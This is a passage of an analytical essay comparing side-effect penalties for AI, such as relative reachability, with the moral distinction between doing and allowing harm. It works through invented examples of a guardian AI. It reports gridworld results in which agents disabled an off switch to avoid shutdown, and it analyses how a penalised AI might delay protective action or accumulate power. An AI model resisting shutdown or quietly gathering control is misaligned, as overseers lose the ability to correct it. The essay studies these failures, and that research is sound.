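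The penalty also discourages moving protection to where it would do more good. Suppose the filter can cover either one region or two others, and every uncovered region will have an epidemic. It currently covers the single region and will stay there if the AI does nothing. Each region either has an epidemic or doesn't, so there are eight possible states. Moving the filter makes the state in which only the two other regions have epidemics unreachable, so the penalty is 1/8. Leaving it in place has no penalty, so the AI would let the two regions have epidemics unless it earned enough task reward for moving the filter. The firefighter faces the same choice when he moves his net to catch two people, and McMahan counts the move as allowing harm.

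### Who decides what doing nothing means

Engineers may settle whether a lapse is penalised before anyone considers the ethics. They could build the DNA filter so that orders go out unless the AI blocks them, perhaps to keep trade moving during a breakdown, or so that orders wait until the AI releases them. If the AI recognises a dangerous order and lets it go out, the penalty is 0 in the first design, where it only has to stay idle, and 0.5 in the second, where it has to release the order. The second design gives better protection, but it stops all legitimate orders whenever the AI breaks down.

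What counts as doing nothing also depends on where the designer draws the boundary of the agent. Switching off the AI stops the screening if the screening program is part of the AI, but not if the program is a separate tool that the AI supervises. A designer could therefore change a lapse from unpenalized to penalized by redrawing the boundary, without changing the programs.

No choice of null action lets the formula distinguish the robot on the chest from Henry in the dust, or makes truncated difference give credit for rescues. But when an agent is already protecting someone, the choice largely settles whether stopping counts as allowing harm. If the designers made "keep screening" the null action, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" for the car, the AI would get a penalty of 0.5 for letting the filter lapse, the same as for switching off a filter that runs by itself.

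## Is making states unreachable the same as harming someone?

Making states unreachable is not the same as harming someone, because an agent can do a lot of either without doing the other. The penalty also does not depend on whether the person affected consented or was attacking someone, or on who owned what was lost. A better baseline would not fix these problems, because they come from what the formula compares with the baseline. The calculations below use invented worlds. Unless stated otherwise, reachability is undiscounted and the agent could still destroy or kill whatever survives.

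### Temporary harm and harmless loss

Suppose a robot gives a man a painful electric shock, and the pain stops when the robot does. The only two states are "well" and "in pain". The robot can get from either one to the other, so without discounting the penalty is 0. With the stepwise baseline, no rollout and γ = 0.99, each step of pain adds 0.005. A hundred steps then add up to about the same penalty as burning one of the town's two archives. At γ = 0.999, it would take a thousand steps of the same pain to reach that penalty.

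The same applies to a theft that the robot could repay. If the robot empties a woman's bank account, the undiscounted penalty is 0 whether it returns the money next month or never, because reachability depends only on what the robot could do. The penalty rises if the theft makes her permanently lose her home and the forecast includes that loss, but her months of worry add nothing. Krakovna and colleagues also note that discounted reachability accounts for how long it would take to restore a state, but not for the reward the agent would have to give up to restore it. A loss that the agent could reverse only by giving up a great deal of reward therefore looks as minor as one it could reverse without giving up any. They suggest adding a term for this lost reward.

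A more detailed description of the world could record that the man once received a shock, and nothing could later undo that fact. But it would have to record everything else too, so a single footstep would make every history in which the agent had stood still unreachable, just as the shock makes every history without the shock unreachable. Alex Turner has similarly argued that entropy may prevent the world from ever returning to exactly the same configuration.

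Turner defends recoverability as the right standard for impact measures in general. Rohin Shah asked him how a measure that uses no information about human values could allow AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go. People might have valued their superiority at games so highly that losing it would have been a catastrophe. Turner answered that a low-impact agent could win while leaving people able to beat it, for example by switching it off. Real catastrophes, he said, destroy people's ability to achieve their goals. Wei Dai objected that people might also have the goal of never causing an instance of extreme suffering. Turner doubted that this was one of their basic goals, and said the point was that people could recover from whatever the agent did.

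This standard makes sense for a designer who mainly wants to prevent human extinction. It is much too weak as a definition of harm, because a torture victim who fully recovers was still harmed.

It is easy to construct an example of the opposite mistake. Suppose a room contains an archive and an old panel of ten on/off light switches connected to nothing. The panel has 1,024 settings, or it can be permanently gone, and the archive can be intact or burnt, so the room has 2,050 possible states. Burning the archive makes half of these states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, while throwing away the panel makes all but two unreachable, for a penalty of 0.999.

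### Whose options count

The penalty measures only the agent's own loss of options. If a robot locks a woman in a room and keeps the key, she can't leave, but the robot can open the door at any time. It can still reach every state, so the penalty is 0. If the robot instead returns a spare key to her house and can never get in again, it loses every state in which it is inside the house. It is penalized for giving up a power over her that it may never have had a right to.

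A penalty can also miss a loss that happens far from the agent. Turner gave the example of a vase broken on the other side of the planet. He said his own penalty, attainable utility, would never count such vases, because they are so far away that breaking them doesn't remove an option for the agent.

Exact relative reachability would penalize breaking the vase, since every state in which it is whole becomes unreachable. But the discounted version gives little weight to anything the agent would have needed a long time to bring about. Suppose the agent permanently poisons the ground where a distant village could have had a well, and nobody would have dug the well unless the agent arranged it. The three states are clean ground, clean ground with a well, and poisoned ground. At γ = 0.99, losing the well adds 0.33 to the penalty if the agent could have had it dug in one step, 0.002 if this would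 have taken 500 steps, and nothing if the agent could never have arranged it, although the villagers lose the same well in each case.

### Consent and ownership

A surgical robot that amputates a leg makes the same states unreachable whether the patient asked for the operation or is shouting at it to stop, so the penalty is the same, but the moral constraint is different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on Quinn's view, a right against being harmed means that harming someone is wrong "unless one wishes to be harmed". Without that exception, harming a man would be just as wrong when he asked for it as when he didn't, and he would have no special say over his own body.

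Ownership makes a similar difference. Suppose a man tells his household robot to burn the old letters in a desk. The penalty is the same whether the letters belong to him or to his sister, but if they are hers, the robot has destroyed someone else's property. On Woollard's account, an agent does harm only if the sequence of facts leads to something that belongs to the victim or a third party, so whether the robot did harm can depend on who owns the letters.

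Philosophers disagree about how far ownership matters. Timothy Hall, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia also reports, treats denying someone a resource as distinct from both doing and allowing harm. He argues that the moral status of a denial depends largely on who has a right to the resource, which is not true of a standard killing or failure to rescue. If he is right, a penalty that ignores ownership will be wrong more often about safety nets and food supplies than about direct attacks.

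### Attackers and bystanders

Most people accept that killing an attacker in self-defence can be permissible, although killing a passer-by would be wrong. Philosophers say that the attacker is liable to the harm, meaning that he has lost his usual protection against it through his own conduct. The reachability formula cannot represent liability.

Suppose two people are carrying guns. One is about to shoot a stranger, and the other is on her way to a shooting range. The agent can permanently jam either gun. Each gun works or is jammed, and the stranger is alive or dead, so there are eight states. In the inaction baseline, both guns work and the stranger is dead one step later.

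If the agent jams the attacker's gun, it loses two of the eight states, those in which that gun works and the stranger is dead, so the penalty is 0.25. If it jams the other gun, the stranger dies anyway and it again loses two states. The penalty is still 0.25, although the agent has disarmed an innocent person and saved nobody. The penalties would be the same if the agent killed one of the two people instead of jamming a gun.

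### Pedestrians, pigeons and cats

Researchers have argued about whether counting options can at least rank losses by how much they matter. The argument began with Krakovna's example of a car that runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. Stuart Armstrong commented that the example showed the need for more semantic structure, meaning information about what the things in a state are and which changes to them matter. He wrote that it is bad for a living pedestrian to become a dead one, but fine for a pigeon on the road to become a pigeon in flight.

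Krakovna replied that the example was about baselines, which should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect, whether on a person or a pigeon. The deviation measure, the part of the penalty that compares the actual state with the baseline, is meant to determine how much each effect matters. She thought measures based on options already do this, because hitting the pedestrian eliminates more options than making the pigeon fly.

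Koen Holtman, who had worked on similar measures, asked about a harder choice, in which the agent must drive over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. He doubted that designers could capture people's specific views on how these lives compare just by adjusting constants in a formula for lost options.

Krakovna's answer works for her own comparison, because a pigeon that flies off can land again, so the undiscounted penalty for startling it is 0. It doesn't work for Holtman's comparison, in which every option kills something. The table gives the penalties in a world with one pedestrian and four pigeons. In the first column of numbers, the pedestrian and each pigeon are either alive or dead. In the second, the designers distinguish nine conditions the pedestrian could be in while alive.

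| What the car kills | Everyone alive or dead | Nine living conditions for the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| One pigeon | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two pigeons | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Four pigeons | 0.94 | 0.94 |

With the simpler description, the agent would run over the pedestrian to spare two pigeons. With the more detailed one, it would run over three pigeons to spare her, but not four. Her protection depends on how many conditions the designers happened to distinguish, and they could protect the panel of light switches in the same way.

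Turner answered Holtman by separating two purposes of impact measures. One is to stop an advanced AI from seizing power. He thought that if designers could do this cleanly at all, they could do it without semantic structure. The other is to discourage unwanted side effects, such as running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. He thought measures could achieve much of this without semantic structure, but not all of it, because some effects depend on values and others are too distant. Krakovna then said she had not meant that semantic structure was unnecessary. She wanted to use as little as possible, but thought designers were unlikely to manage with none.

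All three therefore accepted that a full solution to side effects needs some information about what matters, but they differed over how much and where it should come from.

### Learned weights

Krakovna and colleagues had already suggested one way to supply this information. People often value being able to reach some states much more than others, so designers could weight the loss of each state and learn the weights from human feedback. In the discussion with Holtman, Krakovna added that an agent might learn much of what it needs without direct human input, by observing how people have arranged the world.

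Weighting the states can correct the ranking. In the world with one pedestrian and four pigeons, suppose states differ only in who is alive, each state in which the pedestrian is alive counts 20 times as much as one in which she is dead, and the weights add up to 1. The penalty for killing her then rises to 0.95, just above the 0.94 for killing all four pigeons. A fifth pigeon would raise the penalty for killing all the pigeons to 0.97 and reverse the order again, so the designers would have to choose new weights.

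Consent is harder to add. Suppose the designers record whether the owner of an archive agrees to its burning, and give weight only to the state in which the archive is intact and she objects. If nothing the agent does can change her mind, this works, because the agent is penalized for burning the archive only when she objects. But if the agent could talk her into either view, the weighted state is reachable from the baseline whether or not she agrees to the burning, and burning the archive makes it unreachable. The agent then gets the full penalty even when she agreed, because it could have persuaded her to object.

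Learned weights also undermine one of the penalty's main advantages, that designers can use it without first working out what people value. Turner once listed this value neutrality as a requirement for impact measures. His example of a neutral measure was the share of initially accessible states that remain accessible, which is close to relative reachability. He contrasted it with a neural network that estimates how much "bad change" has occurred. He wanted neutrality because impact measures are most useful if attempts to teach an AI human values fail. A measure that relies on learned values could fail at the same time and for the same reason.

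Holtman argued that learning can hide this dependence without removing it. If "bad impact" means that the agent's owner presses a dislike button, the signal is a single bit, but the owner draws on everything they know about what matters when deciding whether to press it. He made the same point about a rule that the world should stay close to how it is now, because people have already shaped the world to suit themselves.

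Equal weights are not neutral either, because they make the panel of light switches worth more than the archive. Before choosing any weights, designers also have to decide which differences between situations count as different states. After discussing this with Turner and Shah, Krakovna concluded that a measure gives the same results under different descriptions only in special circumstances. Designers must define the measure over the coarsest description that still separates any two situations with different true rewards. Finding that description would require knowing a good deal about the true reward, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

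Shah doubts that any measure can be independent of values, prevent every catastrophe and still let an AI do useful work. He says he has not proved this. Turner replied that it is often hard to tell "it really can't be done" from "I don't presently see how to do it".

A weaker form of neutrality is still possible. Designers could learn weights for the losses people have thought about and keep a small positive weight on every other state, so that the agent is still penalized for irreversible losses nobody mentioned. This would keep part of the penalty's original purpose, but the agent would be neutral only about things nobody had considered, and the small weight would also apply to worthless things like the panel.

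### What a constraint on harming adds

The penalty resembles the moral distinction at most in form. It imperfectly separates effects of the agent's acts from effects the agent leaves alone. Under truncated difference, gains also don't cancel losses. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with a penalty on lost empowerment, where empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its environment. If the agent destroyed one object and replaced it with another that opened up as many new states, its empowerment might not change. Relative reachability would still penalize the loss of the old states, much as a moral constraint still protects a victim when her loss benefits somebody else.

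A constraint on harming also requires a victim, someone whose life goes worse because of the act. She has a claim to whatever the act damages or takes away. She can waive that claim by consenting, and she may lose it by attacking someone. The penalty formula includes her only as part of the description of a state, just as it includes the light switches.

Frances Kamm's account comes closest to connecting the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she holds that a victim has a stronger claim against an agent to things the victim has independently of that agent's current efforts. An inaction baseline roughly describes what would exist without those efforts, but not who has a claim to any of it. Replacing reachability with a person's utility, as the formal definitions of harm do, would identify who is harmed. It might also account for some cases of consent, since a patient who wants an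 operation may be better off for having it. But shooting an attacker lowers his utility just as shooting a bystander does, so the measure still wouldn't account for liability.

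## What would the penalty make a catastrophe-preventing AI do?

With the stepwise baseline and truncated difference, the AI would prevent a catastrophe only if its task rewarded it for doing so. If it could use reversible means, it would act at once. If it had to destroy something, it would often wait until the last moment, when the penalty is lowest. A small example, which applies the formulas of Krakovna and colleagues to an invented town, shows why.

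### Two archives and a laboratory

The town has two archives and a laboratory. Each building is either intact or permanently destroyed, so there are eight possible states. The laboratory's owner is going to burn both archives, and for now the AI can stop him only by destroying the laboratory. If the AI does nothing, the archives will burn after k more steps. Reachability is undiscounted, and until the fire the AI could bring about any of the eight states.

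In the inaction rollout, the steps before the fire carry 1 − γ^k of the weight, and the steps after it carry the remaining γ^k.

If the AI does nothing, it can reach all eight states before the fire but only the two in which both archives have burnt afterwards. If it destroys the laboratory, it can reach four states throughout the forecast, the ones without a laboratory.

The AI therefore loses the four states in which the laboratory is intact. In one of them both archives have burnt. The AI could have reached that state at any time in the baseline, so it counts as a full loss of 1. In the other three at least one archive still stands. The AI could have reached those only before the fire, so each counts as a loss of 1 − γ^k. None of the states without a laboratory becomes harder to reach, and truncated difference ignores the three that become easier. The result is:

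penalty = [3(1 − γ^k) + 1] / 8

Under absolute difference, those three states add 3γ^k to the sum. This exactly offsets the reduction caused by the threat, so the penalty is 0.5 with or without the threat. The table uses γ = 0.99.

| Steps until the fire | Destroying the laboratory, truncated | Destroying the laboratory, absolute | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the fire starts unless the AI acts now) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 |
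| 10 | 0.161 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.363 | 0.5 | 0 |
| No threat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Truncated difference penalizes destroying a harmless laboratory four times as much as destroying one whose owner is about to burn the archives, which counts in its favor. But the last column is zero in every row, so the penalty never gives the AI a reason to act, and any motive to protect the archives has to come from the task reward.

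### Waiting for the last moment

Suppose the AI earns a reward r at the moment it prevents the fire, and discounts future rewards and penalties by the same γ as the rollout. The fire is K steps away, and the AI can destroy the laboratory now or after waiting t steps. The plan is then worth:

value = γ^t × (r − β/2) + (3β/8) × γ^K

The second term doesn't depend on t, so the best time to act depends only on whether r is larger than β/2. If it is, waiting would shrink a gain, so the AI acts at once. Otherwise, waiting reduces a loss, so the AI waits until the last step at which it can still stop the fire. The penalty is then β/8, so the AI acts only if r is larger than β/8 and otherwise lets the archives burn.

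With β at 10, the thresholds are 1.25 and 5 points. An AI that would earn 3 points for stopping a fire 100 steps away would lose 0.63 points overall by acting immediately. It would gain 0.16 by acting 50 steps before the fire and 0.64 by acting at the last moment, all measured from the present.

This AI waits because the closer the fire gets, the less of the future it gives up by destroying the laboratory. Waiting can be wise when it brings better evidence or gives somebody else a chance to step in, but this AI already knows what will happen, so it learns nothing by waiting.

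The AI would also take large risks to delay acting. Suppose it is certain to prevent the fire if it strikes 50 steps ahead, but may be too late if it waits until the last moment. With the same numbers, it would still wait as long as the chance of being too late is below about 43%. People who depended on the archives would not accept that risk when the only benefit is a smaller penalty in the AI's reward.

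Designers can't remove the problem just by choosing a better β. The AI will act at once only if r is above β/2, which is also the penalty for destroying a harmless laboratory. If the reward function mistakenly gave r for destroying a harmless laboratory that resembled a dangerous one, the penalty would then be too small to stop the AI. With r between β/8 and β/2, the AI would spare the harmless laboratory, but it would wait until the last moment to stop the real threat.

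A cautious team might start with a high β and lower it until the AI did something useful. With r at 1 point, the AI would ignore the fire until β fell below 8. With β between 2 and 8, it would act at the last moment. If a trial ended before that moment, the AI would look as passive as it had at higher values of β, and the team might keep lowering β until the penalty barely restrained it.

### Locks and bombs

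Now suppose the AI can also lock the laboratory, and the lock will hold even if somebody switches the AI off. The archives stay intact, and the AI could still open the laboratory or destroy any of the buildings. Locking the door makes no states unreachable, so the penalty under truncated difference is 0. The AI therefore gains nothing by waiting and locks the door immediately for any positive reward.

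An AI that can choose between a lock and a bomb will choose the lock unless the bomb earns it enough extra reward. This is the best result the penalty gives in the example.

When only destructive means will work, the penalty restrains the AI least in the worst emergencies. Destroying the laboratory at the last moment has a penalty of 0.25 if the owner is about to burn one archive, 0.125 if he is about to burn both, and 0 if the fire would also destroy the laboratory. In a town with ten archives, all about to burn, the penalty for destroying the laboratory is 1/2,048, which subtracts about 0.005 points of reward when β is 10.

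Most people would agree that a greater threat can justify more drastic defence. The penalty also falls as the threat grows, but this is because the baseline contains less for the AI to destroy, not because the AI saves more. The table illustrates this with a bomb that destroys archive A along with the laboratory. It compares the AI's options at the last moment, when both archives are about to burn.

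| What the AI does | What survives | Truncated difference | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Laboratory | 0 | 0 |
| Locks the laboratory | All three buildings | 0 | 0.75 |
| Destroys only the laboratory | Both archives | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Destroys the laboratory and archive A | Archive B | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Destroys all three buildings | None | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Under truncated difference, the AI has no reason to spare archive A. The archive would have burnt if the AI had done nothing, so destroying it adds no penalty, even though a more careful strike would have saved it. If the larger bomb were slightly quicker or cheaper to use, the AI would choose it. Ten steps earlier, the larger bomb would have a penalty of 0.185 and the careful strike 0.161. The incentive to wait makes this problem worse, because the AI tends to act when the difference between the two penalties has disappeared.

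Absolute difference ranks the four ways of stopping the owner in the opposite of a sensible order. The lock has the highest penalty because it preserves the most, and the bomb that destroys everything has the lowest. The penalty would also be 0.75 if the AI only warned the police and they locked the laboratory, as long as the forecast included their response.

Absolute difference removes the incentive to put off destroying the laboratory, because the penalty is the same at every step. The AI destroys it immediately if r is above β/2 and never does otherwise. The AI also has a reason to use the lock early. Locking the laboratory a hundred steps before the fire has a penalty of only 0.27, because most of the forecast's weight falls on a period when the archives would have survived anyway.

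### How much depends on the example

The exact thresholds depend on the invented town, and some of the behaviour depends on the AI knowing the future. Suppose the owner is 50% likely to attack, and the AI earns r only if the threat was real. At the last moment, the penalty for destroying the laboratory is 0.3125, since the archives survive in half of the possible baselines. The expected reward is r/2, so r must exceed 0.625β before the AI will act. This is five times the threshold for a certain attack, although the expected reward has only halved.

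This extra caution is useful if the AI's forecast is well calibrated. In the town with ten archives, the penalty at the last moment is roughly half the probability that the attack won't happen. It is 0.25 if the AI is 50% sure of an attack and about 0.005 if it is 99% sure. An overconfident AI that wrongly predicted a catastrophe would therefore lose most of its restraint. In describing Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, *Low impact agency* notes a related assumption, that the agent does not tamper with its own model of the world to deceive itself.

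The incentive to wait disappears if the AI doesn't know when the attack will come. Suppose the owner has a 1% chance of setting the fire at every step. Waiting doesn't bring the AI closer to a known date, so the penalty for destroying the laboratory stays at about 0.31. With β at 10, an AI that would earn 4 points acts at once, while one that would earn 3 points never acts. Both would have waited until the last moment if they had known the date.

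If the rollout uses a γ below 1 but the AI doesn't discount its task reward or penalties, it loses nothing by delaying. It then waits until the last moment for any r above β/8.

The thresholds have these levels because every state has the same weight. If the designers distinguished nine conditions of the intact laboratory, the thresholds would rise from 0.125β and 0.5β to 0.225β and 0.9β. If they described only the archives, destroying the laboratory would carry no penalty. Under either change, the AI would still get no credit for saving the archives and no penalty for letting them burn.

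### The off switch

An AI that prevents catastrophes can do its job only while it is running, so it has a reason to stop its operators from switching it off. Two experiments tested whether side-effect penalties would discourage this kind of interference.

Both used a gridworld that Turner and colleagues introduced. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, but a shutdown ends the episode before it can get there unless it disables an off switch. In their version, it has two steps to disable the switch. The best outcome is for the agent to accept the shutdown and earn nothing.

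Krakovna and colleagues found that, under relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty used the truncated difference but left it alone when the penalty used the absolute difference. Attainable utility gave the same pattern. They had no results for the stepwise baseline because their method of computing rollouts relied on an assumption that this environment violates. Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility with the stepwise baseline and found the same pattern.

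| Penalty and baseline | Krakovna and colleagues | Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, truncated, initial inaction | Disabled the switch | Disabled the switch |
| Relative reachability, absolute, initial inaction | Left it alone | Not tested |
| Attainable utility, truncated, stepwise | Not tested | Disabled the switch |
| Attainable utility, absolute, stepwise | Not tested | Left it alone |
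| Attainable utility, absolute, starting state | Left it alone | Disabled the switch |

*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of both papers, says the two teams ran their comparisons separately and got similar results except with the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues think their starting-state agents left the switch alone because disabling it was irreversible. Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent left it alone only when they gave the penalty more weight. They expected an agent using relative reachability with the stepwise baseline and absolute difference to leave the switch alone, but did not test that combination.

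An agent with no penalty also disabled the switch, so truncated difference didn't cause the problem, but it failed to prevent it because staying on counts as a gain in reachability, which it doesn't penalize. Truncated difference treats an agent that stops its operators from shutting it down the same way as an agent that saves an archive from a fire someone else started.

Even absolute difference works only if the forecast extends to the shutdown. Turner and colleagues describe an auxiliary goal that gives the agent 1 point for every step it stays on. At their γ of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 points for this goal. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. A one-step comparison therefore shows a gain of only 1 point, and the version of their agent that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch.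 If the forecast assumes that the agent keeps doing nothing until the shutdown, nearly all of the 250 points count as a gain.

The result also depends on how designers represent a shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that the pattern does not hold in an older test world, where an interrupted agent gets stuck but the episode continues. The result shows how the formula treats a shutdown, but it is weak evidence of how often a more capable AI would try to avoid one, because it comes from tiny worlds in which the agent had only one way to resist.

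A coming shutdown also lowers the penalty for doing damage, much as a coming catastrophe does. In the two-archive town, suppose the operators will switch the agent off in two steps, and the formula treats every state of the town as unreachable from then on. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the penalty for burning an archive now is about 0.01, compared with 0.5 if the agent were staying on. The archive is just as valuable to the town, but the penalty is lower because the agent was about to lose all of its options anyway. The penalty is the same whether or not burning the archive helps the agent avoid the shutdown.

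### Gaining power

An AI can gain options in ways other than disabling an off switch. Suppose archive B is locked and the AI can't get in. It can burn only archive A, so it can reach two of the town's four states. If it obtains the key, it can reach all four. The penalty for taking the key is 0 under truncated difference. Under absolute difference it is 0.5, the same as for burning an archive.

If the AI later gives up the key and can never get it back, it can no longer reach the two states in which archive B has burnt. The penalty for returning the key is therefore 0.5, even under truncated difference. Truncated difference thus penalizes the AI for giving up power over the archive but not for gaining it.

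This matters more for a guardian AI than for a robot that carries boxes, because keys, cameras and control over machines all help with the guardian's task. An AI that already holds the key to the laboratory can stop the owner without destroying anything. The task reward encourages it to collect such powers before any threat appears, and truncated difference penalizes this only if the AI makes some state unreachable along the way. Goertzel's AI Nanny could extend its control of the world without a penalty, but would be penalized for eventually handing that control over.

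An absolute-difference penalty would penalize the AI for taking control as well as for giving it up, but would also penalize it for rescuing people. The penalty for taking control is also easier to evade. *Low impact agency* reviews an argument that an agent can get around limits on its gains, but not limits on its losses, by building a second agent it doesn't control.

The penalty's preference for reversible means also looks less reassuring for an AI with this much power. It encourages the guardian to lock the laboratory instead of bombing it, but a guardian that watched many laboratories could, without incurring any penalty, lock them all and keep their owners out for as long as it chose.

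## Do the reasons for the distinction hold for a machine with a duty to protect?

Most of the reasons against doing harm apply to a machine, but few of the reasons for permitting an agent to allow harm do. A woman crushed by a machine loses as much as she would if a person had crushed her, so her claim to protection is the same. The permission to allow harm exists mainly so that people can lead their own lives, and a guardian AI probably has no life of its own. A duty to protect weakens that permission further, but it barely weakens the constraint against doing harm.

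### A say over one's own body

Quinn defends the distinction by imagining a morality without it. In a case like Foot's, where a man is stuck on the road in front of a rescue party, the party would then be allowed to drive over him, regardless of his wishes, whenever the people awaiting rescue stood to gain more than he stood to lose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Quinn concludes that the man's body would then belong to the community, because it is his only if his say over it can override the greater needs of other people.

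Frances Howard-Snyder objects that Quinn's rationale supports special rights of some kind, but not necessarily rights against being harmed. A morality could instead rank rights over the upper half of the body above rights over the lower half. That ranking would be arbitrary, but she finds its rationale no worse than Quinn's.

In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard (2013) tries to fill this gap, starting from two cases. In both, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, and he will die unless he gets to hospital at once. In the first case, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but he would then reach the hospital too late. In the second, a boulder is blocking the road, and Bob can get past only by pushing it down the slope onto Victor. Most people think Bob may drive on in the first case but may not push the boulder in the second, although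 in both cases he can survive only if Victor dies.

Woollard explains the difference by describing two ways of intruding on what belongs to someone else. If Bob pushes the boulder, his behaviour intrudes on Victor's body, which she calls causal imposition. If morality required Bob to stop the rolling boulder, the requirement would intrude on Bob's life by making his car available for Victor's needs, which she calls normative imposition. She argues that something really belongs to a person only if it is protected from both. A laptop isn't really its owner's if other people may use it whenever they want, or if she has to type out strangers' work on it whenever they would gain more than she would lose.

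Morality therefore needs a constraint on doing harm, which protects potential victims, and a permission to allow harm, which protects people who could help. Everyone benefits from both, because anyone could be in danger one day and able to help the next. A guardian AI, though, is nearly always the one who could help.

### From drivers to driverless cars

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Frances Kamm points out that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a human can. Reasons against harming that rest on the victim's status therefore seem to apply to both. But reasons that rest on the agent's personal point of view might not apply to a machine without subjective experience.

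In one case from Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* (2023), a driverless car is taking a patient to hospital down a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped in front of it. If the car stops, the patient will die, but if it continues, it will crush the pedestrian. Woollard thinks the car must stop, and that any ethics of driverless cars would be utterly implausible if it let the car continue.

It is harder to say whose constraint the car would break by continuing. Heavy rain doesn't violate the rights of the people it drenches, and some philosophers think a driverless car is closer to the weather than to a person. Woollard replies that people already treat drivers as doing what their cars do. If a car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver is too frightened to swerve, he counts as doing harm even though he has not moved. Nobody has quite this relationship with a driverless car, so societies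 may need a convention about who counts as doing what the car does. They could choose a human being or the car itself. Woollard thinks either would be a legitimate extension of existing practice, and that the constraint would then apply.

Woollard reaches a different conclusion about the permission to allow harm. Geoff Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. A driverless car, which Woollard assumes is empty, can brake and let him hit the crowd, or accelerate into him, which would kill him but save the pedestrians. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require the car to intervene. Woollard leaves open whether the car may kill the motorcyclist, but asks who would find the requirement too demanding if killing him is permissible.

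It is probably not the car, since its body doesn't belong to it as a person's does. It usually isn't the programmers either, because they have to decide how the car will behave in such situations anyway, and programming it to act requires, in principle, no more of them than programming it not to. Woollard makes exceptions for cases where the makers would risk legal liability for a contested killing, or where the rule would cause unwanted behaviour elsewhere. Otherwise, she thinks a society could reasonably allow driverless cars on its roads only if their designers made them minimise traffic deaths whenever possible.

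Some of the protection returns when the car carries passengers. If the car drives into danger to save somebody, it takes its passengers' bodies with it, even though they don't have to do anything. Woollard suggests that where a human driver would have a permission to allow harm, the machine has a constraint against harming the people inside it while helping others. The same constraint would apply to a guardian AI that ran a building's ventilation and could contain a poisonous gas only by trapping some of the occupants with it.

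If a machine with a duty to protect has no inner life, the constraint against doing harm can still apply to it, but the permission to allow harm loses its usual justification. The standard reachability penalty fits this result badly because it puts no limit on allowing harm, which is the part of the moral distinction that is hardest to justify for a machine.

### Responsible agents

Samuel Scheffler bases his defence of the distinction on the agent rather than the victim. He argues that anyone who accepts a moral requirement thinks she must regulate her own conduct. Regulating conduct is something a person does, not something she lets happen, so she already gives special importance to what she does. He then argues that moral requirements must reflect this importance. A morality that required people only to make the best use of their opportunities would treat everyone's conduct as a means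 of producing outcomes. But whether someone deserves blame doesn't depend on whether blaming her would have good results.

This argument applies to a guardian AI only if the AI regulates its own conduct for moral reasons. According to Woollard, Christian List thinks engineers could build driverless cars that make moral judgements and count as morally responsible. Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves think autonomous machines are more like natural disasters than agents. They argue that an agent must act on beliefs or desires, that beliefs and desires require consciousness, and that machines will lack consciousness for at least the immediate future. On their view, the only moral question about a machine's behaviour is whether its results are good or bad, so the best world would be one where machines acted to maximise good outcomes.

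They do not conclude that people should build such machines. They find it hard to see why designing and deploying a machine that will kill a woman named Agatha is less wrong than killing her oneself. The constraint on harming therefore still applies to the engineer, even if the machine has no obligations. Sven Nyholm adds that a machine acts under human supervision if people can adjust its settings and switch it off, and he thinks people can be held responsible for what it does.

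Engineers have lives of their own, which could restore the permission to allow harm in the same way. A company may have no duty to build a guardian. But once it has built one, a rule that makes the guardian ignore dying people protects nobody's life or body unless intervening would burden someone. In that case, the designers should weigh the burden on that person directly instead of giving the machine a general permission to stand by.

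### The lifeguard

A sunbather who watches a swimmer drown may have done something terrible, but a lifeguard who does the same has also failed at her job. Swimmers rely on her, and other people may not attempt a rescue because she is there. She can't excuse herself by saying that she didn't cause the death.

Even people without such a job sometimes have to make large sacrifices. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Woollard says that someone passing a pond would have to save a drowning child even if the rescue would almost certainly break her legs, though she wouldn't have to give her life. Woollard thinks morality can require substantial sacrifices of someone who is personally involved in an emergency. A person is involved if she is physically close, is the only one who can help, or has had a personal encounter with the victim. Woollard wants such requirements to be rare, so that people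 mostly keep their bodies and belongings for their own use.

A lifeguard has agreed to be available to swimmers during her working hours. A guardian AI is always on duty, so it has no private life that depends on emergencies being rare. The remaining limits on its duty are its computing power and the needs and wishes of other people. Its operators may need their equipment elsewhere, and the people it protects may want it to leave them alone.

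A mandate may even make a failure to protect count as doing harm rather than allowing it. Woollard says in the same interview that the absence of something becomes part of a harmful sequence if people normally take its presence for granted. If Bob pumps the oxygen out of a bedroom while a woman sleeps there, the lack of oxygen is part of how she dies. By similar reasoning, a guardian that stops screening dangerous orders could count as doing harm if its town takes the screening for granted.

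Ownership supports the same conclusion, as it did with the safety net. Woollard holds that if Bob drives a parked car out of the boulder's path and Victor dies, Bob merely allows the death if the car is his own, but does harm if it is Victor's. A guardian that belongs to the town is more like Victor's car, because if somebody withdraws it, the townspeople lose protection that was already theirs.

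The lifeguard's duty doesn't permit her to harm people, however. She may not push a bystander off the pier to reach five swimmers sooner. In a similar case from Kamm, a driver is taking five people to hospital for antivenom before a plague of poisonous snakes reaches the town. He will be too late unless he drives over a healthy person in the road. Kamm thinks he may not do it. The case would be no different if driving an ambulance were his job.

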